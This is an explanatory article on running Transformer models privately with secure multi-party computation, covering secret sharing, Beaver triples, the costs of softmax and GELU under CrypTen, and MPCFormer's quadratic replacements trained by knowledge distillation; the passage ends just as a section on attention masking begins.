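# Private Transformer inference with secure multi-party computation and knowledge distillation

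## What does it mean to run a Transformer on data nobody else can see?

Private inference means running a machine-learning model without the provider learning the user's input or the user learning the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine what the model does. In ordinary online services, the provider's servers process the user's text unencrypted. This matters more now that people give medical records, legal filings and proprietary code to services built on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models.

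Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is one way to run a Transformer on private data. MPC protocols let several parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the output. Cryptographers have had general methods for this since the 1980s, but they are slow, especially for a function as large as a Transformer. MPCFormer, a system from 2022, reduced the running time by replacing the slowest functions inside the model with faster ones. It then recovered the lost accuracy through knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another.

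### What each side may learn

*MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) uses GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to illustrate the conflict. Either programmers show their code to the company that runs the assistant, or the company gives them the model's proprietary weights.

If the user and the provider had a go-between they both fully trusted, the user would give it the text, the provider would give it the weights, and it would run the model, return the answer and forget the rest. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines security by comparison with this imaginary arrangement. A real protocol is secure if nobody can get more out of it than they could with the go-between. To prove that a protocol is secure, one writes a program called a simulator, which receives only a party's own input and output and fabricates a record of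 the messages that party would have seen. If nobody can tell the fabricated record from a real one, the real messages revealed nothing that the party could not have worked out from its own input and output.

The standard does not hide everything. In the usual arrangement, which *EncFormer* (2026) follows, the client supplies the input, the server supplies the model, and both know the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. The client also learns the answer. *SecDTD* (2026) treats that disclosure as inherent, since a result that nobody receives is useless. Within these limits, most systems protect both the input and the weights. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026 and found that 49 do so.

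### The parts of a Transformer layer

A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer has two parts, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*.

The first half is attention, which lets each token draw on the others. The layer multiplies the token vectors by learned matrices to get three new matrices: queries Q, keys K and values V. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is an attention score, a measure of how much the second token matters to the first. Softmax then turns a token's scores into positive weights that sum to one:

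softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer uses these weights to average the value vectors, so the whole step is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of a key vector.

The second half is a feed-forward network, which treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The original Transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. BERT-type models use GELU, a smooth relative of it:

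GELU(x) = (x/2)·(1 + erf(x/√2))

Here erf is the Gauss error function, an integral with no simple closed form. GELU is almost zero for strongly negative inputs and almost equal to x for strongly positive ones, with a gentle bend in between.

Each half also has a LayerNorm, which stops the numbers from drifting as they pass through many layers. It subtracts a vector's mean from every entry, divides by the vector's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

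Matrix products use only additions and multiplications, while softmax, GELU and LayerNorm also need exponentials, divisions, square roots or comparisons. On ordinary hardware the matrix products account for most of the work, but under MPC the other three operations do.

Most experiments in this field run on BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT is an encoder, which means it reads a text in a single pass, lets each token attend to the tokens on both sides of it, and produces vectors that describe the text. To build a classifier, such as one that judges whether a film review is favourable, a developer adds one output layer and fine-tunes the whole model by training it further on labelled examples. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters, while BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Both are much smaller than current commercial models,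 which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. BERT is a convenient test case because it gives a complete answer in a single pass, whereas a model that writes text needs a pass for every token it produces.

### Secret shares

MPCFormer and many related systems rely on additive secret sharing, which splits each secret number into random-looking numbers, called secret shares, that add up to it. The arithmetic is modulo a fixed number Q, so totals wrap around to zero when they reach Q, as hours do on a clock.

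With Q = 100 and a secret x = 3, the user draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 61, keeps it, and sends the provider 42, because 61 + 42 = 103, which is 3 modulo 100. The provider can conclude nothing about x from 42. If the secret were 77, the user's share would have been 35, which was just as likely to be drawn as 61, and the same reasoning applies to every other possible secret. This secrecy does not depend on the difficulty of any mathematical problem, so no amount of computing power would help the provider.

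The two parties can add shared numbers without communicating. Suppose the provider's secret is y = 4, which it splits into 88 for the user and 16 for itself. Each party adds the two shares it holds. The user gets 61 + 88 = 149, which is 49 modulo 100, and the provider gets 42 + 16 = 58. These are shares of the sum, since 49 + 58 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Multiplying a shared number by a public constant also takes no communication, because each party multiplies its own share.

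Real systems use a far larger Q. MPCFormer runs on the MPC library CrypTen (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) and represents each number in 64 bits, so Q = 2⁶⁴. Standard 64-bit integer arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴. Negative numbers take the upper half of the range, much as 98 stands for −2 when Q is 100.

Shares are integers, but a neural network computes with fractions, so the parties must encode the fractions as integers. CrypTen uses a fixed-point format, which multiplies each real number by a large power of two and rounds to the nearest integer. With a scale of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, the number 1.5 becomes 98,304. Encoded numbers can be added directly, but multiplying two of them also multiplies their scales, so the parties must divide by 2¹⁶ after every multiplication, a step called truncation.

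Two parties can truncate without exchanging messages if each divides its own share. The result is wrong when the two shares don't wrap around Q in the usual way, which has a probability of roughly the size of the encoded number divided by Q. For the product 1.5 × 2 at the scale above, that is about seven in ten billion. The risk grows quickly with three or more parties, so CrypTen then uses a round of communication to count the wraps and correct for them. A round is one exchange of messages between the parties and takes at least one network delay.

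### One multiplication, step by step

Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. The product of x₁ + x₂ and y₁ + y₂ contains the cross terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, and neither party holds both factors of either term. The cryptographer Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. Before the computation starts, the parties obtain secret shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. These three numbers are called a Beaver triple, and each secure multiplication uses one up.

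To multiply x by y, the parties compute shares of ε = x − a and δ = y − b, which takes only local subtraction. They then send each other those shares, so that both learn ε and δ. Since x = ε + a and y = δ + b,

xy = (ε + a)(δ + b) = ab + εb + δa + εδ = c + εb + δa + εδ

Everything on the right is now either public (ε and δ) or shared (a, b and c), and no term multiplies two shared numbers, so each party can compute its share of xy alone.

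With x = 3, y = 4 and the triple a = 5, b = 7, c = 35, the parties reveal ε = −2 and δ = −3. The formula gives 35 − 14 − 15 + 6 = 12. The table shows the same calculation in shares modulo 100.

| Quantity | True value | User's share | Provider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 61 | 42 |
| y | 4 | 88 | 16 |
| a | 5 | 27 | 78 |
| b | 7 | 50 | 57 |
| c = ab | 35 | 70 | 65 |
| ε = x − a | −2 (that is, 98) | 34 | 64 |
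| δ = y − b | −3 (that is, 97) | 38 | 59 |
| xy | 12 | 95 | 17 |

The last row comes from the formula. The user computes 70 + (−2)(50) + (−3)(27) + 6 = −105, which reduces to 95 modulo 100. The provider computes 65 + (−2)(57) + (−3)(78) = −283, which reduces to 17. Only the user adds εδ = 6, because the total must include it exactly once. The shares add up to 112, which reduces to 12.

The provider has seen ε = 98 but still knows nothing about x. It would have seen 98 if x were 3 and a were 5, or if x were 50 and a were 52, and so on for all hundred possible values of x. These are all equally likely because a is uniformly random and the provider's share of a reveals nothing about it. Here a works as a one-time pad, an encryption key that the sender uses once and throws away.

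The parties must use each key only once. If they also used a = 5 to mask a second input, x′ = 9, they would reveal 4, and the provider could subtract the earlier −2 to find that the two inputs differ by 6. A computation with a million secret multiplications therefore needs fresh randomness for each one.

The parties also need to leave the product in shares. If they revealed 12 to the user, who knows that x = 3, the user could divide and get the provider's 4. In a full run, the parties keep every intermediate value in shares and reveal only the final answer to the user.

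The method extends to whole matrices, which makes it usable for neural networks. The parties take random matrices A and B with C = AB, mask the two secret matrices, and apply the same formula. A matrix product of any size takes one round, although the amount of data sent grows with the matrices. Squaring needs less communication than general multiplication. It uses only a random a and its square, and the parties reveal one masked value, ε = x − a, instead of two. They then compute x² = a² + 2εa + ε², which for x = 3 and a = 5 is 25 − 20 + 4 = 9. MPCFormer's replacement functions are quadratics, so they benefit from this reduction in communication.

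In principle, additions and multiplications are enough to approximate any smooth function. Comparisons, such as checking whether a shared number is negative, fit the scheme badly because the answer depends on the top bit of the secret, which neither share reveals. To make comparisons, CrypTen has the parties convert their shares into binary shares, which split each bit of the number separately, then extract the sign bit and convert it back.

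### Where the triples come from, and who must not collude

Someone has to make the triples without any party to the multiplication knowing a or b in full. This does not require the input, so systems usually do it in advance. The literature calls the work before the input arrives the offline phase and the work afterwards the online phase. The three common ways to make triples differ in whom the user must trust.

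In the pure two-party setting, the user and provider make the triples themselves. Each draws its own shares of a and b, and the hard part is again computing the cross terms, a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. They can use homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that the computing party cannot decrypt. The user sends a₁ encrypted, and the provider multiplies the ciphertext by b₂, adds a random number r and returns the result. The user decrypts this to get a₁b₂ + r and the provider keeps −r, so they now hold shares of the cross term. They can also use oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two messages without the sender finding out which. No third party needs to be trusted, but the offline phase takes a lot of computation and communication.

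CrypTen avoids that overhead with a trusted dealer, a third party that makes the triples and hands out the shares. Knott and colleagues chose this for efficiency and planned to add versions without a dealer. The dealer never needs to see the user's text or any masked value, but it does know a, so the user must trust it not to reveal a to the provider. In the example above, a provider that sees ε = −2 and learns from the dealer that a = 5 can compute x = 3. CrypTen's security proof holds even if all but one of the computing parties pool what they know, but it does not count the dealer as one of those parties. MPCFormer describes inference as a computation between two parties and reports times measured on CrypTen, so its published speeds are for the dealer setting.

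The third arrangement adds a third computer to the online phase and needs no triples. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses it to run Transformers. The method, called replicated secret sharing, splits a secret into three shares, x = x₀ + x₁ + x₂, and gives each of three parties two of them. The first party holds x₀ and x₁, the second x₁ and x₂, and the third x₂ and x₀. When the parties multiply x by y, the product expands into nine terms xᵢyⱼ, and for every term at least one party holds both factors. Each party adds up three of the terms, masks the total with a random number chosen so that the three masks cancel, and sends the result to one neighbour. After this single round, each party again holds two shares. Any two parties can reconstruct the secret, so the scheme is safe only while no two of them cooperate.

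PUMA points out that the dealer setting and the three-party setting can involve the same three participants: the provider, the user and an outside helper. In both, the user loses all protection if the helper and the provider collude. The settings differ in the work the helper does. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) finds neither method clearly better, since triples are more efficient in the online phase and replicated sharing does well over the offline and online phases together.

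Parties are non-colluding if they do not pool their information. Mathematics does not enforce this, so designers look for participants with a reason not to collude. An auction of Danish sugar-beet contracts is widely considered the first commercial use of MPC. Its three computing parties represented the farmers' association, a research project and the only company in Denmark that processed sugar beets. The farmers did not want the company to learn what their bids implied about their costs, so they had good reason not to collude with it.

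Nearly all of these systems also assume that the parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. A malicious party may do anything, such as sending false numbers to see what the other side's reaction reveals. Protecting against malicious parties adds considerable overhead. Of the 62 systems in the audit by Das and colleagues, 55 assume semi-honest parties, four defend against malicious ones, and three are unclear. The audit classes 27 of the systems as two-party and 16 as client-server, while the rest use helpers, groups of servers or other arrangements. Two systems that report the same running time may therefore require quite different amounts of trust.

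### Teaching one model to imitate another

The protocols above can run an unmodified Transformer, but very slowly. The other way to save time is to change the model, and knowledge distillation makes drastic changes possible. In general, it trains a student model to reproduce the outputs or internal states of a teacher model that already works well.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They proposed treating a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a network of a different form could also learn. They argued that people wrongly identify this knowledge with the network's particular weights.

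A teacher model's outputs are useful for training a student because they contain more than the right answer. A classifier that sees a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two carries information about how the teacher generalizes. The label "BMW" omits this information. To give these small probabilities more influence in training, Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw scores, called logits, by a temperature T before applying softmax. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01 at T = 1, and 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19 at T = 5. The student trains at the same high temperature to match these softened probabilities, usually with a second, smaller goal of predicting the true labels. After training, it runs at T = 1. At very high temperatures, matching the softened probabilities amounts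 to minimizing the squared difference between the two models' logits.

Their test on handwritten digits shows how much a small network can learn from a large one. The large network made 67 errors on the test set. The small network made 146 when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened outputs. In another version, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training data, so it could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities the large network gave that digit on pictures of other digits. After they corrected one bias value, the small network still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

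A student can also learn to match the teacher's internal states, such as the vectors each layer outputs. This guides its training at every stage of the computation, not just at the end, which helps when the student is hard to train. Li, Shao and colleagues use this method because quadratic functions tend to make deep networks unstable to train.

Distillation is usually used to shrink a model, but the student doesn't have to be smaller. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) defines distillation broadly as moving knowledge from a cumbersome model into a convenient one, and a model can be cumbersome for reasons other than size. In MPCFormer, the teacher is the original Transformer, whose softmax and GELU are slow to compute on secret shares. The student is a copy with the same number of layers and parameters, but with faster functions in place of those two. The provider does all the training beforehand,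 on its own data and without cryptography.

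## Why is a Transformer so slow under multi-party computation?

BERT-base processes a 512-token text in under a second without any protection. When Li and colleagues ran the unmodified model on CrypTen, with the two parties on separate cloud machines, it took 59.0 seconds. The parties spent most of that time exchanging messages, mostly to compute softmax and GELU.

### Computation, rounds and data

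The running time of a secure computation is roughly the sum of three parts:

time ≈ local computation + (rounds × network delay) + (data sent ÷ bandwidth)

The local computation each party does on its own shares is slower than usual because shares are 64-bit integers, while the fast matrix libraries for graphics processors (GPUs) expect floating-point numbers. CrypTen works around this by splitting each integer into four 16-bit pieces, so that every multiplication becomes a sum of ten products. Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Inference*, ran CrypTen on a laptop with a single party, so there was no communication, and small neural networks were still about 50 to 200 times slower than normal.

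The number of rounds depends on how many steps have to wait for an earlier result. The parties can do a million multiplications in one round if none of them needs the result of another, but they still have to send the data for each one. Each multiplication reveals two masked values, and each of the two parties sends a 64-bit share of both, for a total of 256 bits. Batching therefore reduces the number of rounds per input more than the data per input, because the whole batch shares the same rounds. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) used batches of 128 inputs for this reason when measuring the throughput of MPC systems.

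Distance between the parties makes both network terms worse. An image classifier that Seo and colleagues ran in 0.31 seconds inside one data-centre zone took 72.7 seconds when the parties were split between Seoul and Stockholm.

Counting floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) is a common way to predict a model's running time, but it works poorly under MPC. The count covers only local computation, which took 21% of the 59 seconds, and it ranks the operations in the wrong order. Multiplying two 768 by 768 matrices takes 453 million ordinary multiplications, but the parties exchange only about 19 megabytes, in one round, because they mask the two matrices rather than each product. Doing the multiplications separately would require exchanging 14.5 gigabytes. Checking whether a number is negative takes one instruction on an ordinary processor but seven rounds in CrypTen.

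### Seven rounds for one comparison

A comparison requires finding the top bit of a shared number, and the earlier example with shares modulo 100 shows why that is hard. Shares of 61 and 42 add up to 03, while shares of 61 and 49 add up to 10. The leading digit of the sum is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the leading digits of the shares are 6 and 4 in both. The parties therefore have to work out the carries from the lower digits without revealing any digit.

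The parties start by splitting each bit of each share into two random-looking bits, one for each party. They don't need to exchange messages for this, because they generate the random bits from seeds they agreed on in advance. Then they add the two shares in binary. On bits shared this way, they can compute an XOR (which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1) without communicating, but an AND (which is 1 when both are) takes a round, since it is a multiplication. CrypTen's adder finishes in six rounds by working out how carries pass through pairs of neighbouring bits, then groups of four, eight, 16, 32 and 64. Passing the carry along one bit at a time would take dozens of rounds.

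Each party can now pick out its share of the top bit b without communicating, but the rest of the model needs b in ordinary additive shares. The dealer therefore supplies a random bit r, shared in both forms. In the seventh round, the parties reveal z = b XOR r, which tells them nothing about b because r is random. They then use their additive shares of r to compute additive shares of b = r + z − 2rz. If b = 1 and r = 0, then z = 1 and the formula gives 1. If b = 0 and r = 1, then z is also 1, but the formula gives 0.

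The table lists the resources that the basic operations use with CrypTen's default settings, based on the per-unit figures in *SecFormer* (2024), a later system built on the same library.

| Operation on shared numbers | Rounds | Data sent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 0 |
| Squaring | 1 | 128 |
| Multiplication | 1 | 256 |
| Comparison | 7 | 3,456 |
| Exponential | 8 | 1,024 |
| Inverse square root | 18 | 6,400 |
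| Reciprocal | 36 | 10,368 |

### Softmax

Each attention computation produces a row of scores for every token, with one score for each token in the text. To turn a row into weights, the parties must compute an exponential for every score, a division and a maximum.

CrypTen approximates the exponential by repeated squaring:

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶

The parties can divide x by 256 and add 1 without communicating. Since 256 is 2⁸, they then square the result eight times, which takes eight rounds. For x = −1 this gives 0.3672, close to the true value of 0.3679. The formula fails for extreme inputs. At x = −512 it gives (−1)²⁵⁶ = 1, although the true value is practically zero. *Characterization of MPC-based Private Inference for Transformer-based Models*, by Wang, Suh and colleagues, lists this narrow working range as a separate problem, because inputs outside it can ruin a model's accuracy.

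Large positive scores cause overflow. With CrypTen's scale of 2¹⁶, a score in the low twenties is enough to make the last squaring exceed 64 bits. The standard remedy is to subtract the row's largest score from every score first, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged and keeps every exponential at 1 or below. Finding the largest score is trivial on ordinary hardware, but under MPC the parties compare the scores in pairs, then compare the larger scores from those pairs, and so on until one remains. A row of 512 scores needs nine stages, and each stage has to wait for the one before. At seven rounds per stage, the comparisons take 63 rounds. Each stage also needs a multiplication to keep the larger score of each pair without revealing which one it was.

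For the division, CrypTen computes the reciprocal of the row's total by Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess y for 1/x with a closer guess, y(2 − xy). Starting from a guess of 0.3 for 1/4, the first three steps give 0.24, 0.2496, and 0.25 to five decimal places. CrypTen runs ten steps of two multiplications each, and it needs another exponential to make the first guess.

The parties compute only one reciprocal per row of 512 scores, which adds about 20 bits per score. The exponential adds 1,024 bits per score, and the maximum adds about 3,450 because finding the largest of 512 scores takes 511 comparisons. Measurements by Wang, Suh and colleagues in *Characterizing and Improving MPC-based Private Inference for Transformer-based Models* are consistent with this estimate. When they removed the maximum from softmax, only to time the rest, softmax ran seven times faster on CPUs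 and nine times faster on GPUs.

Better software has since reduced the maximum's share of the running time. Using an optimized version of CrypTen, Huang and colleagues found that the maximum caused less than 20% of the MPC overhead for single inputs and less than 10% for batches. In the earlier experiment, softmax took 40% of the run at the same length of 128 tokens, so the maximum must have taken about a third of the total.

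### GELU and LayerNorm

CrypTen approximates the error function inside GELU by summing the first terms of a series, x − x³/3 + x⁵/10 and so on, and multiplying the total by 2/√π. The parties need further multiplications to compute the higher powers of x. BERT-base applies GELU to 3,072 numbers per token in each of its 12 layers, or 18.9 million numbers for a text of 512 tokens. The approximation is also accurate only near zero. According to *SecFormer*, CrypTen's average error on GELU is 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1, but more than 30,000 for inputs between −5 and 5.

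LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation requires an inverse square root, which CrypTen also computes by Newton's method, replacing the guess y with y(3 − xy²)/2 three times. The parties do this only once per vector, so LayerNorm causes little traffic. In *SecFormer*'s timing of BERT-base, it used only 0.49 gigabytes of communication but still took 6.6 seconds, most of which must have gone into communication rounds and local work. The breakdown by Li and colleagues does not list LayerNorm separately.

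### Where the 59 seconds went

Li and colleagues ran their test on two Amazon cloud machines, each with one GPU, connected by a 10-gigabit network. These are their figures for the whole model:

| Function | Computation (s) | Communication (s) | Total (s) | Data sent (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 5.9 | 34.1 | 40.0 | 50.3 |
| GELU | 1.4 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 14.8 |
| Matrix products | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
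| Other | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | not listed |
| Total | 12.5 | 46.5 | 59.0 | |

Communication took 79% of the time, and softmax and GELU together took 86%. Dividing the data by the communication time gives about 1.5 gigabytes per second for each of the three main functions, so on this fast link, communication time depended almost entirely on the amount of data and little on the number of rounds.

The rerun reported in *SecFormer*, also with 512 tokens, took 71.1 seconds. Softmax again required 50.3 gigabytes of communication, but GELU required 28.7 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as in the earlier test. Together, softmax and GELU again took about three quarters of the time.

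Knott and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in image classifiers. CrypTen took 2.49 seconds to run ResNet-18, which has no attention layers, and 8.47 seconds to run a vision Transformer, whose softmax required a lot of communication. They concluded that architectures designed for ordinary GPUs may be a poor fit for MPC, and suggested that researchers design models specifically for it.

### Why long texts are worse

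For a text of n tokens, each attention head computes n rows of n scores. BERT-base runs 12 heads in parallel in each of its 12 layers, so it computes 144n² scores, or 37.7 million for 512 tokens. The number of GELU inputs grows only in proportion to n. The model has half as many scores as GELU inputs at 128 tokens, the same number at 256, and twice as many at 512.

The traffic in *SecFormer*'s tests closely follows the number of scores. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 2.67 times as many scores as BERT-base for the same text. Its softmax required 134.1 gigabytes of traffic, also 2.67 times as much as BERT-base's.

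Wang and colleagues timed a 12-layer model with vectors of 1,024 numbers, using CrypTen on two GPU machines in the same server rack. At 128 tokens, MPC made the whole model 12 times slower, with matrix products running 3.5 times slower, softmax 465 times and ReLU 1,372 times. At 1,024 tokens, the whole model ran 316 times slower, and softmax took up to 85% of the time.

They also found a slowdown that does not come from any non-linear function. A language model begins by looking up each token's vector in a large table. Under MPC, fetching one row would reveal which token the user typed, so the parties multiply the whole table by a vector that is 1 at the right row and 0 everywhere else. With a table of 250,002 rows, lookups became 2,523 times slower and took 12% of the run at 128 tokens. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the lookup speed by splitting the table into several smaller ones,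 which slightly reduced the model's ability to predict words.

### Without a dealer, matrix products become expensive

Matrix products are fast in these tests because the dealer multiplies the random matrices A and B in the clear. Without a dealer, the user and the provider must do that work with cryptography. If they did it one number at a time, they would need a Beaver triple for every multiplication. Huang and colleagues put BERT-base at about 22 billion floating-point operations for a text of 128 tokens. About half of them are multiplications, so the parties would need about 11 billion triples. Finding the softmax maxima for the same text takes only about 2.3 million comparisons.

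Designers of two-party systems therefore put much of their effort into matrix products. *Iron* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes them with homomorphic encryption and packs many matrix entries into each ciphertext, so the client and server send less data. Replacing softmax and GELU with faster functions saves a smaller share of the total time in such a system, because the matrix products still take as long as before.

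## Which functions does MPCFormer replace, and with what?

MPCFormer replaces softmax and GELU, which together took 51 of the 59 seconds when Li and colleagues ran BERT-base on CrypTen. The provider supplies a trained Transformer, a dataset for the task the model will do, and a set of replacement functions that its MPC system can compute quickly. The provider first swaps every softmax and GELU for one of these functions, then uses distillation to train the altered model to imitate the original.

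The parties run the same CrypTen protocols on a different model, so replacing the functions does not weaken the protection. A provider with another MPC system can choose other functions. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, call changing the model in this way a model-level optimization, as opposed to a faster protocol for the original model.

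MPCFormer leaves LayerNorm unchanged. *PriViT* (2023), a later system for Transformers that classify images, also keeps LayerNorm, because its designers found it far harder to approximate with polynomials than softmax or GELU.

### A quadratic in place of GELU

Under MPC, the cheapest function that isn't a straight line is a quadratic, which needs a single squaring. Li and colleagues replace GELU with a function they call Quad:

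Quad(x) = 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5

The parties square x in one round and compute the rest of Quad without communicating, because the coefficients are public. For a 512-token text in BERT-base, Quad needs about 0.3 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 14.8 for GELU.

The idea comes from private inference on convolutional networks. In *Faster CryptoNets*, Chou, Beal and colleagues (2018) ran these networks under a homomorphic encryption scheme that supports only addition and multiplication, so it cannot compute ReLU directly. They searched for the quadratic with the smallest worst-case error, allowing only coefficients that are powers of two because these make encrypted multiplication faster, and arrived at 0.125x² + 0.5x + 0.25 for ReLU. This is within 0.25 of ReLU for inputs between −4 and 4, but the error grows quickly outside that range. To keep the inputs small, they put batch normalization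 before each activation function, which rescales the inputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Li and colleagues reuse this polynomial on the grounds that GELU and ReLU have similar values, which is fair, since the two never differ by more than about 0.17. However, the last two coefficients in their version are the other way round. This makes no difference to the cost under MPC, but it gives a worse fit for small inputs:

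| x | GELU | Quad | Chou and colleagues' quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.996 | 2.375 | 2.875 |
| 10 | 10 | 15.5 | 17.75 |

Quad has its minimum at x = −1 and rises on both sides, so it gives 0.875 at both −3 and 1, while GELU gives almost 0 at −3 and 0.84 at 1. Large inputs are a bigger problem because Quad's squared term dominates, and BERT has no batch normalization to prevent them. BERT does apply LayerNorm, but a matrix multiplication comes between it and GELU, so the GELU inputs can be of any size.

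Quadratics had already reduced accuracy in deeper convolutional networks. On handwritten digits, Chou and colleagues' network with only two activation layers scored 99.09% with the quadratic and 99.13% with ReLU. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their network with eight convolutional layers fell from 86.76% with ReLU to 75.99% with the quadratic.

Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2020) responded in *Delphi* by replacing only some of the ReLUs. Their planner takes a network and a minimum accuracy, and searches for a mixture of ReLU and quadratic layers that meets the minimum. During training they also capped the size of the gradients, which determine how far each step changes the weights, and phased in the quadratics slowly. According to their slides, the most efficient mixture lost less than 2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph test with 100 classes. Removing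 ReLUs without replacing them lowered accuracy by more than 10%, so the quadratics helped preserve accuracy.

MPCFormer has no such planner. When the provider chooses Quad, Quad replaces the GELU in every layer. For convolutional networks, *Sisyphus* (2021) calls using low-degree polynomial activations "a cautionary tale" in its subtitle.

### Cheaper ways to turn scores into weights

The first replacement for softmax dates from 2017, when Mohassel and Zhang, in *SecureML*, put ReLU in place of the exponential. Li and colleagues call it 2ReLU:

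2ReLU(x)ᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) / Σⱼ ReLU(xⱼ)

The results are never negative and add up to one, so they still work as weights. If no score in the row is above zero, the total is zero and the division fails. In that case Mohassel and Zhang give every entry the same weight.

They used the function in the output layer of a small digit classifier, which two servers trained under MPC. It reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for ordinary training with softmax. Keller and Sun (2020) tested the function again in *Effectiveness of MPC-friendly Softmax Replacement* and advised against it. In networks with two or more layers, it cut training time by less than 25% and lowered accuracy every time. For example, after 20 passes through the data, a two-layer network reached 93.4% accuracy with 2ReLU and 97.6% with softmax.

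That conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to attention. A digit classifier computes softmax over ten scores per image, so there is little time to save, whereas BERT-base computes it over 37.7 million scores for a single 512-token text. Keller and Sun also point out that a trained classifier often doesn't need softmax, since the largest score already identifies the answer. Attention does need the softmax outputs, because the next step multiplies the value vectors by them.

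2ReLU still needs a comparison for every score, to find out whether it is positive. Li and colleagues therefore went further and replaced the ReLU with a square. They call the result 2Quad:

2Quad(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ + c)² / Σⱼ (xⱼ + c)²

MPCFormer sets the public constant c to 5. The table shows the number of secure operations for one row of 512 scores, with rounds based on CrypTen's default settings.

| | Softmax | 2ReLU | 2Quad |
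|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 511, in nine stages | 512, all at once | 0 |
| Exponentials | 512 | 0 | 0 |
| Squarings | 0 | 0 | 512 |
| Multiplications | 1,023 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Reciprocals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds | 117 | 45 | 38 |

2ReLU uses as many comparisons as softmax, but it is faster because the parties can do them all in parallel and don't compute exponentials. Neither 2ReLU nor 2Quad needs the row's largest score, because ReLU and the quadratic grow too slowly to overflow. For example, shifting and squaring a score of 20 gives 625, while the exponential gives about 485 million. 2Quad also uses no comparisons, so the parties exchange about 400 bits per score, compared with about 4,000 for 2ReLU.

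2Quad still needs a division, which accounts for 36 of its 38 communication rounds and matters mainly when the parties are far apart. *PriViT* avoids this division by squaring the scores and dividing by the number of tokens, a public constant, so the weights no longer add up to one. It also keeps softmax for some rows and learns during training which ones, much as Delphi's planner keeps some of the ReLUs.

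### What 2Quad does to the scores

Suppose a row has the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. With c = 5, the shifted squares are 49, 36, 25 and 16, which add up to 126. The three functions give these weights:

| Score | Softmax | 2ReLU | 2Quad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.13 |

2Quad keeps the order of the scores but makes the differences between their weights smaller. Under softmax, each extra point of score multiplies the weight by 2.7, while under 2Quad, going from a score of 1 to 2 multiplies it by only 1.36.

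The flattening is much worse in a long row. If one token out of 512 has a score of 10 and the rest have 0, softmax gives that token 98% of the weight. Under 2Quad its square is (10 + 5)² = 225, but the other 511 squares are 25 each and add up to 12,775, so it gets 1.7%. A model can still concentrate its attention under 2Quad, but the tokens it should ignore need scores close to −5, since (−5 + 5)² = 0, and training with softmax doesn't push their scores toward that value.

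Below −5, lower scores get larger weights. A score of −8 gives a square of 9, the same as a score of −2, and a score of −12 gets as much weight as a score of 2. A larger c moves the turning point lower, but it also makes the weights more even. With c = 100, the four scores in the example get weights between 0.24 and 0.26. With c = 0, the scores 1 and −1 get the same weight. Li and colleagues report that c = 5 worked well and conclude that the choice is flexible, but a result for one value isn't enough to support that conclusion.

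Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged but changes the 2Quad weights. For example, adding 10 to each of the four scores changes the 2Quad weights from 0.39, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.13 to 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20.

### The masking fault

Programs that process several texts at once usually pad the shorter ones with filler tokens, which the model must not attend to. The standard method is to add minus infinity to each filler token's score before softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the token gets no weight. In practice, programmers often add a very large negative number instead.

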